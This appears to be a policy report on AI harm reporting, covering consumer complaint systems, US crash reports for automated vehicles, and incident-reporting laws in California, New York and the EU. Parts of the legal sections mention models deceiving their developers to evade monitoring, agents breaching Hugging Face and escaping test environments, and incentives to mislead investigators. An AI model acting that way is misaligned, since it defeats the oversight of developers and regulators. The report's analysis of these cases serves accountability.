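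Many YouTube viewers and drivers had already suspected what these projects found. The statistics made it harder for a company to dismiss each person as an isolated case. But both projects asked a fairly narrow question and measured things their designers had chosen in advance. A system open to any kind of complaint would have to interpret much messier reports.

Feedback on AI scribes is messier. In one hospital system, clinicians sent free-text notes about a scribe's mistakes, and researchers grouped similar comments together. They found types of error that could endanger patients. Dai and colleagues give an example of a pattern worth acting on, a tendency to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A hospital that knows this can warn its doctors to check those entries and ask the supplier for a fix. But all the reports came from clinicians. The Australian patient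 whose notes falsely mentioned psychedelic mushrooms would have had no way to report the error, although she was best placed to know that the entry was wrong.

### False reports and missing reports

People can manipulate a reporting system that is open to the public. In the worked example, six false reports in a row from supposed members of the group would raise the score from 1 to 34 and trigger an alarm. A company's supporters could instead file ten spurious complaints from outside the group, which would cut the score to about a tenth of its previous value and could delay an alarm for a long time. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same population. Dai and colleagues can relax that assumption somewhat, but not enough to cover an organised campaign.

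The CFPB's experience shows how hard it is to filter such reports fairly. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, and one credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of these. It may have received most of the false complaints, or it may suspect fraud more readily than other companies do. The CFPB has found that companies interpreted the options for returning a complaint differently. Complaints returned for suspected fraud do not appear in the public database, so a company's suspicion alone is enough to keep a complaint out.

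Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of the field, mentions software at credit reporting agencies that rejects batches of complaints with phrases in common. People who ask ChatGPT to draft their complaints may well submit similar phrases, so the software could reject many genuine complaints as a single campaign.

Identity checks are more promising, but they also keep honest people out. The CFPB now requires anyone who creates an online account to verify both an email address and a mobile number. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that this makes it harder to get help. Someone without their own mobile phone would have to complain another way or give up.

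Other people stay silent because they don't know they can report, or because it takes too long. A report button inside a chatbot would reach its users at the right moment, but not the parents of a teenager who uses it. Paying for useful reports would attract more of them, and probably more dishonest ones too. Studies of the problems that residents report to their cities have found that groups differ in what they report and how often, and some offer statistical methods to estimate or correct for the gaps. An administrator could also investigate a sample of cases, including those of people who did not complain. That seems the most reliable way to find a harmed group that never reports, but it costs much more than waiting for complaints.

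### Who pays, and who has to answer

Outsiders who collect reports often depend on foundation grants and can disappear when the funding ends. Dai and colleagues mention that UberCheats, a browser extension once praised for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. FairFare grew out of an earlier project, DriversSeat, and it is unclear whether anyone ever used the data drivers gave to DriversSeat. People may not report again if their earlier reports vanish.

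Public funding isn't always safer. In November 2025, CU Times' *CFPB Report Flags Widespread Debt Collection Violations as Bureau’s Future Uncertain* (2025) reported that the CFPB had warned courts it could run out of money early in 2026. The agency was still forwarding complaints that August, but WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes a proposal to cut the team that handles them by 40% from its size at the start of 2025. The agency's decision to stop publishing complaint narratives also shows that new leadership can close part of a public record when no law requires it to stay open. The agency withdrew the narratives without public consultation, although Pluta notes that it had introduced them after months of consultation and about 30,000 letters.

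Even a well-funded reporting system with sound statistics may achieve nothing if the developer ignores the results. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study but never disclosed whether the study had changed its recommendations, so nobody outside the company can tell what the volunteers' reports achieved. A developer that runs its own reporting system can also decline to publish what it finds.

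Dai and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee a way around this, but hope that careful choices about who runs the system will help. A stronger remedy would be to extend the CFPB's requirement that financial companies respond to a customer's complaint within 15 days. When a test raises an alarm about a group of customers, a regulator could set a deadline for the company to explain the pattern publicly and say what it will change or why it will change nothing.

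## US crash reports for automated vehicles: mandatory and open data

Since 2021, the US government has required companies to report crashes involving cars that drive themselves or help a human drive, whereas complaint systems depend on people choosing to report. Anyone can download most of the data as a spreadsheet. NHTSA, the regulator that investigated the school bus case in Atlanta, runs the scheme under a rule called the Standing General Order.

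### Who must report, and when

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) binds only the 106 companies it names, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia. A car owner, a cyclist or a city can complain to NHTSA but can't add an entry to the dataset.

The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* (ADS), like the one in Waymo's cars, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. *Level 2* driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human keeps watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name. However, Tesla reports its robotaxis in Austin as ADS.

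A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. The window allows for the time it takes to hand control to a human, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system is driving. A crash can count even if the company's car touches nothing, for example if it brakes suddenly and two other cars collide as a result.

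| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| None of these, but a tow truck removed a vehicle | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and the company's car crashed alone or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
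| Only property damage, up to $1,000, and another vehicle struck the company's car | No report | No report |
| A near miss | No report | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash, whether from its own car, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for related violations.

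Waymo's car touched nothing in the Atlanta school bus incident, so the order did not apply (bottom row) and NHTSA had no report from Waymo about it.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 review

Until an amendment in June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They also had to report every ADS crash, however slight, and file a monthly form even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule kept company staff on call at weekends, while the agency itself often took several days to follow up. The amendment also lets one company report for several involved in the same crash. NHTSA estimates that the companies' annual workload fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

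The reduced paperwork also means that some information is no longer reported. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objects most to the change in reporting for Level 2 cars that need a tow. If a driver-assistance system steers a car into a ditch and the car has to be towed, but no airbag opens and nobody goes to hospital, the public dataset will no longer include the crash.

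In 2026 NHTSA needed new approval to keep collecting the reports, so it asked for public comments. It received fourteen, four of them from one person. Most supported the order but proposed changes, all of which NHTSA rejected for now in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). For example, it declined to require reports of near misses because this would have added to the companies' burden. The current reporting requirement lasts three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment. The agency can also attach reporting conditions to individual permissions. In July 2026 it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to carry passengers in a vehicle without manual controls, provided that Zoox keeps supplying data, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

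### What a record contains

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts the dataset, offers separate files for ADS, Level 2 and crashes where the company did not report which system was on. These are the main fields:

| Field | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Company, make, model and model year | Everything |
| Vehicle identification number | All but the last six digits |
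| Date | Month and year |
| Road surface, object struck, any police investigation | Everything |
| Version of the driving system | Nothing, if the company claims confidentiality |
| Whether the car was inside its *operational design domain*, the conditions the system is designed for | Nothing, if the company claims confidentiality |
| Narrative of the crash | Everything except passages the company marks as confidential |

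A company that wants to withhold one of the last three ticks a box and sends NHTSA a justification. The agency keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

The version field gives less information than its name suggests. An earlier form had separate boxes for hardware and software versions, according to NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, but the current order asks for the name of the version, which can be a trade name. A trade name would not have settled the dispute in Austin over Waymo's fix.

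### Reading one record

In June 2026, at 2:53 a.m., an SUV ran into a Waymo car in Scottsdale. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the narrative Waymo filed. The Waymo car was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane, with its driving system on. The SUV came from behind "at a high rate of speed", crossed two lanes, swerved right and hit the Waymo car's rear right side. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

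If the account is accurate, the car could hardly have avoided the collision, because it was waiting at a red light. According to the account, the crash was reported because somebody went to hospital. The order counts anyone hurt in the crash, whichever vehicle they were in. Someone who sorted the spreadsheet by severity would therefore find a serious injury beside Waymo's name, and would have to read the narrative to learn that the Waymo car was stationary.

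The narrative omits the SUV's speed and whether anyone was in the Waymo car. It also places Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona, and NHTSA publishes such text as the company submits it. The account comes only from Waymo, and the SUV's driver might describe the crash differently. A resident who wanted to compare it with a police report would have to search without the day or the street names, which the public version leaves out. Waymo has no duty to find out whether the injuries were worse than it first reported, though it must file an update if it learns that they were.

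Some commenters wanted independent checks on the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports, and that it already consults police reports, news stories and complaints. Not waiting for verification is reasonable for an early warning, but the public sees the company's account without the results of any checking.

### Why the totals can't rank companies

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these drive, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from the dataset alone. Companies also don't all know about the same share of their crashes. A robotaxi operator watches its fleet closely, but a carmaker sells its cars to private owners, and some cars send back little or no crash data. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post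 two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called after a month. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed that collection to detect crashes. A carmaker that invests in detecting crashes will therefore look worse in the dataset than one that doesn't.

Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to receive such data to be required to check it for crashes. NHTSA answered that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer the objection, because the definition covers only information a company has received, and Ford had received none.

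Late reports also distort the totals, because a company's recent record looks better than it is until they arrive. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier.

Each row in the spreadsheet is a report, and one crash can have several reports, so counting rows overstates the number of crashes. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, of which some 445 will be updates to earlier ones. Two companies may also report the same crash if they know different things about it. NHTSA adds a "Same Incident ID" so that users can group the reports, but it warns that the ID can be missing or wrong when a company has made an error such as entering an incorrect vehicle number.

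### Adding the miles

*Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), an analysis of public data by Bloomberg rather than by the carmaker, took its crash count from Tesla's reports to NHTSA. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's analysis, gives an estimated distance of 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human driving is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash about four times as often.

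Fourteen crashes is a small sample, but chance alone probably can't explain the gap. If the mileage is right, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one crash in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000, and even the lowest rate in that range is more than twice the benchmark. However, the mileage is an estimate, and the two figures may count different things, because an ADS operator has to report minor scrapes that a human driver might never mention.

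Tesla had withheld the crash narratives, which bear on who was at fault, when Bloomberg did its count. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* covers July 2025 to March 2026. In six of the 17 crashes, somebody else hit the Tesla while it was stationary, and in a seventh an SUV ran into the back of it as it crept forward at 2 mph. Removing these from the crash rate would be fair only if similar collisions were also removed from the benchmark, which presumably includes them because human drivers get hit at red lights too. All 17 cars also had a human safety monitor on board who may have prevented other crashes, so the rate describes the software and the monitor together and may understate how often the software alone would crash.

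Results for Waymo look much better. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, considers the company's crash data promising but narrow. NAMIC, an association of insurers, wants more data on the frequency and severity of claims, the causes of crashes and the cost of repairs before its members price automated miles differently from human ones. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a study in which the robotaxis' advantage over human drivers was widest in Phoenix. If the advantage varies that much by city, a council elsewhere can't assume the same benefit on its own streets. It would need local mileage and a local crash rate for human drivers.

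NHTSA has refused to collect mileage under the order. It describes the dataset as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it can demand mileage in an investigation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the car industry, cites the missing mileage as a reason to doubt the value of the data, which lack "context or normalization". Yet none of its recommended changes would add mileage. It wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports and the smallest ADS crashes, partly because carmakers have to review every crash they hear about to decide whether it must be reported.

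The burden argument has some force for Level 2, where the cars belong to private owners and half of new models now offer some form of the technology. It is much weaker for robotaxis, because an operator that charges passengers by the trip surely knows how far its cars drive. Adding one number a month from each operator, its total mileage, would make the dataset far more useful to the public.

### The case for confidentiality, and the reply

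How readers understand a crash can depend on the report's narrative, as one of the 17 Tesla crashes shows. In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of the street and would not move on, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. While the narrative was withheld, the obvious reading was that the software had driven into the fence. Electrek reported in May 2026 that Tesla had released the text. Another remote operator hit a construction barricade in January 2026.

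As with the remote worker's mistake about the school bus in Austin, leaving out the human's part suggested the wrong remedy, in this case better sensors instead of better training or a better view for remote staff. The crash was reportable as an ADS crash, presumably because the software had been on within the previous 30 seconds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to shorten that window to five seconds, which could remove some crashes of this kind from the dataset.

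Tesla had been the only ADS operator to withhold every crash narrative. It argued most fully for secrecy in a lawsuit that the *Washington Post* brought under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its technology works, and perhaps to work out how many crashes involved each one. In a submission to an NHTSA investigation, Tesla also claimed that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm" because the documents explained how its system works and how the company analyses failures. That claim is stronger for engineering documents than for a short description of a crash.

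Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge largely agreed with Tesla, finding that the hardware and software versions and the crash narratives qualify as confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm. The judge was not convinced that NHTSA had shown any harm from disclosing whether the cars were within their operational design domain.

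Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that information about a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility compete in the same market and publish detailed narratives, which supports this argument. Tesla's point about versions is stronger, because a rival could learn something from a list of crashes by version. But buyers and pedestrians would want the same information. A legal test based on competitive harm gives that information more protection the more it reveals about which version crashes most.

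The order already offers a compromise for narratives by directing companies to bracket the specific passages they consider confidential and to keep their claims narrow. If NHTSA had insisted on this with Tesla, the company could have hidden any technical detail and still told the public that a human was steering.

### What the reports have changed

The order's clearest effects are inside NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the order's reports prompted an investigation in October 2024 into about 2.4 million Teslas. The suspected defect was that FSD did not detect when poor visibility impaired it or warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA opened a follow-on investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

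In a smaller case, NHTSA identified 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin, including some in which the car changed lanes into another vehicle (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). The agency opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. Avride has to report its crashes under the order, so NHTSA may well have learned of these crashes from those reports, although it also uses complaints and news stories.

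Journalists are the most visible users of the dataset outside the agency. Besides Bloomberg's count, there is *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), which covers deaths involving Tesla's driver assistance. In Congress, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited the order in a letter asking NHTSA's administrator to look at "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety claims.

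Decisions that outsiders changed are harder to find. The best candidate is Tesla's release of the robotaxi narratives, which Electrek had demanded repeatedly. The court did not force the release, which came about a month after the judge had accepted that crash narratives could stay confidential. Tesla may have responded to the criticism, or it may have noticed that the full accounts made it look better than the bare count did. It continued to redact crash details after the release. In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons that Tesla had redacted.

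State governments face the same redactions. The transport departments of Virginia and Texas were among those who raised concerns about public access to the reports or their accuracy. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from sharing confidential material even with states. The agency also wants federal rules to replace what it calls a "patchwork" of state laws. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would support a national data system only if it barred states and cities from imposing their own reporting rules. Under such a ban, a city council could not require robotaxi operators to disclose the missing mileage or street names, and would have to rely on the public spreadsheet.

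## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

The federal crash order puts most of each report in a public spreadsheet, but it covers only vehicles. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious harm from other kinds of systems. Companies send these reports to an authority, and the public gets at most a summary.

### Who has to report what

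The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model or have begun a training run of that size. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any *critical safety incident*, which means one of four things:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
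- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

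New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. The original bill had broader reporting requirements and would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

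New York kept a faster deadline than California. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislative leaders got this changed to 72 hours from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Requiring only reasonable belief probably matters more than the shorter deadline, because establishing that a model deceived its developer could take months, and a company in California could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until then.

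The EU's AI Act creates two separate duties to report *serious incidents*. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies to providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses borrowers. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the most powerful ones. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55 reports.

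| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay" |
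| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| May the public report? | Yes | Yes | No, but people can complain about breaches of the Act | No, but some companies must accept reports from outsiders |
| What authorities must produce | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No summary | No summary |
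| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice | 2 August 2025 |

Both states also give companies 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

Anthropic waited nine days after noticing the false murder tip in Philadelphia before telling the police. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, that wait would have met California's reporting deadline but missed New York's. Neither deadline would have applied to the ten weeks before the company noticed the tip.

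California and New York can fine only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million in California. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report but faces no such fine if it doesn't.

The Commission published a reporting template for Article 55 in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that its fields match a code of practice that companies may choose to sign. The law itself requires only "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures. Under the code, signatories must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident,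 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Companies that have not signed must still report, but they have more room to argue about what to include and how soon. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### Which EU duties apply now

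The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the provisions postponed in the text from the Council of the EU (2026). But that text postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore argue, with good reason, that it currently has no high-risk system to report on.

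The exemption could last well beyond 2027. If a bank bought its loan software in 2025 and the provider never redesigns it, the provider may never have to report that the software discriminates. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefit office's risk-scoring system, must comply by August 2030 even if they are not redesigned.

The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups report to the AI Office, which forwards the reports to the authority in the provider's home country, whereas the ordinary rule sends reports to the country where the incident happened. If a chatbot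 company based in Ireland caused a serious incident in Portugal, the new rule alone would not ensure that the Portuguese authority heard about it.

The omnibus did not delay the duty for general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. ComplexDiscovery confirms that the AI Office's full enforcement role still began on 2 August 2026.

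### How much harm has to happen first

The state and EU definitions give very different results for some fairly ordinary events:

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable under Article 55 on the Commission's reading, which is not binding |
| A model sends police a false murder tip that ends up in spam | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
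| One person dies after a chatbot encourages suicide | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable if the underlying model has systemic risk, because indirect causes count |
| A bank's software unlawfully refuses loans to members of one ethnic group | Not reportable | Reportable once Article 73 applies to the software |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise the states' definition for mostly covering events that everyone would hear about anyway. If an AI system helped to kill more than 50 people, the government would find out without a report. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of stolen weights and loss of control, even when nobody was hurt.

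The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, so it could in principle reveal something new. But its conditions are hard to judge from outside the company and sometimes from inside it. Determining whether a model deceived its developer or merely took an unexpected route to its goal requires an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a report should help to produce such findings, but this definition requires a company to have them before it reports. According to GovAI, California officials concluded that the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment had clearly met the threshold.

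The EU definition covers more everyday harm, but it was written for AI systems in use and does not fit the models those systems are built on well. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, so an attack that damages only data might not qualify. To fill this gap, the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but a company could challenge that in court.

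### Should more companies have to report?

Under the state laws, who must report depends on the computing power used in training. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this overlooks much of the risk from *agents*, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Their memo, from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to the RAISE Act. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use.

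The memo makes a related argument about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it, so a reporting duty that applies only to developers will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

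Suppose a small software firm downloads an open-weight model and builds an agent that can read email and make payments. A travel agency installs the agent, which then sends a customer's savings to a fraudster. The travel agency knows about the incident and the software firm may learn of it from a complaint, but the state laws don't require either to report it. The model's developer never hears of it, and if the model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the developer wouldn't have to report the incident anyway, however large the loss.

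Matias and Zhang are right about this gap in who must report. The laws do account for autonomy in what must be reported, since cyberattacks and thefts by unsupervised models can count as catastrophic risks. California's legislators also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models, below the current threshold, may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but an updated definition of a frontier developer would still leave out the travel agency.

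Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities. This is close to what Matias and Zhang want, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed it along with the other main requirements.

In their memo, Matias and Zhang also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that no reliable method exists to prevent this. If so, the category of incident that depends on catching a model's deception will be the hardest to report. They also say that transparency will be unreliable without standards for reporting incidents and analyzing them afterwards. Because the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, Matias and Zhang recommend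 reducing the burden of reporting and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

There is a serious case for keeping the duties narrow. Hochul objected that the original RAISE bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 53 is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents it as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology.

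A narrow duty also limits how many reports reviewers must read. The CFPB already doubts how much its large volume of complaints can show. Matias and Zhang mention that Meta's agent service, Muse, quickly reached more than four million users. If every mistaken booking by an agent were reportable, a small state office could easily overlook an important report.

The argument that reporting is burdensome is weaker for frontier developers. A report to California need only contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. An engineer could write that in an hour, but deciding whether the event qualifies is likely to cost more, because lawyers have to interpret terms such as "loss of control". A broader but simpler criterion, such as any unauthorised access to an outside computer system, might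 save a company money.

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies send brief notices about a wide range of events, and detailed reports only about serious ones or when officials ask. They would also let companies submit less urgent reports at regular intervals, so that engineers could deal with emergencies first. This seems a good arrangement for frontier developers, who are few and have safety staff. Travel agencies and other businesses that use AI agents would need a clear threshold for reporting, such as a certain sum of money lost or number of accounts affected, because the state could otherwise receive more notices than it could read.

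### What reaches the public

California's reporting portal is already open. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to it and invites both developers and members of the public to submit critical safety incidents confidentially. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review reports from the public. It also doesn't entitle members of the public to a reply.

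The form is also hard for outsiders to complete. They have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but the evidence of deception or loss of control would usually be in the company's logs, which they cannot see. For most people, then, the form will be useful only after a visible disaster.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no one has been hurt, so they can disclose some near misses that their employer has no duty to report. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them every month on any investigation. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports.

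The public can't obtain the incident reports themselves, because California and New York exempt them entirely from public records laws. California's legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That could justify withholding some details temporarily, but not a whole report permanently. The federal crash order has a more proportionate rule, under which companies mark the passages they consider confidential.

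California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If they redact anything, they must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as they safely can. Readers can then tell withheld facts from unknown ones, which they can rarely do with incident records. Californians can read what a company promises to do after an incident, but they have no matching document that shows what it did.

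Members of the California Legislature may see more, because the emergency office or the attorney general can send them reports. Sending them is optional, and the sender must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) warns that even legislators may receive redacted copies. In New York, the office can choose to pass reports to other government bodies, and the copies remain exempt from disclosure.

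Everyone else will have to rely on the annual summaries. California's first is due from 1 January 2027 and goes to the Legislature and the governor. The law doesn't explicitly require Cal OES to publish it, but the office lists such documents on its public *Reports to the Legislature* web page, so it will probably appear there.

The summary will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed, so it can omit reports from the public that nobody reviewed. Anonymity also limits what the office can publish, because only a few companies train frontier models and almost any detail could identify one of them. If the office received two reports in a year, it might publish little more than the count and a general category for each.

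If the first summary contains no incidents, a legislator won't be able to tell from it whether 2026 was a safe year, the definition excluded what happened, or companies failed to notice or report it. The summary also doesn't have to include a denominator for calculating the rate of incidents.

New York's version of the report, due from 2028, could be more informative. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the office add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe near misses that companies disclosed elsewhere and name the companies. The section also calls for the office to recommend changes to the law. The office must send the report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of two technology committees. Large developers pay the office's costs, which should help it hire people who understand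 the reports it receives.

European authorities receive much fuller reports than those in California and New York, at least from companies that signed the code of practice. These reports must cover the timeline, the people affected, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. Neither state requires a report to include corrective action, so an official in California could know about an incident but not whether the company had fixed anything. But the AI Act does not require authorities to publish serious-incident reports or an annual summary of them.

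The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but it does not include incident reports. A loan applicant could look up a bank's software there and learn what it is for, but not whether the provider had reported cases of discrimination to an authority.

She has two indirect ways to learn more. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents from the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work, and she could ask one to investigate. The AI Office must also publish its formal enforcement decisions on the systems it supervises, including the parties' names and any penalties. She could learn from these what happened and what the authorities did about it, but only if the case reached a decision.

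Arnold and Llerena point out that public disclosure also improves investigations. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach, outside researchers quickly raised questions about how secure the test environment had been and how long detection took. An authority that keeps a report to itself loses this help. Once the immediate danger had passed, it could publish a short entry for each incident with the company, date, type of event and corrective action, without revealing sensitive details.

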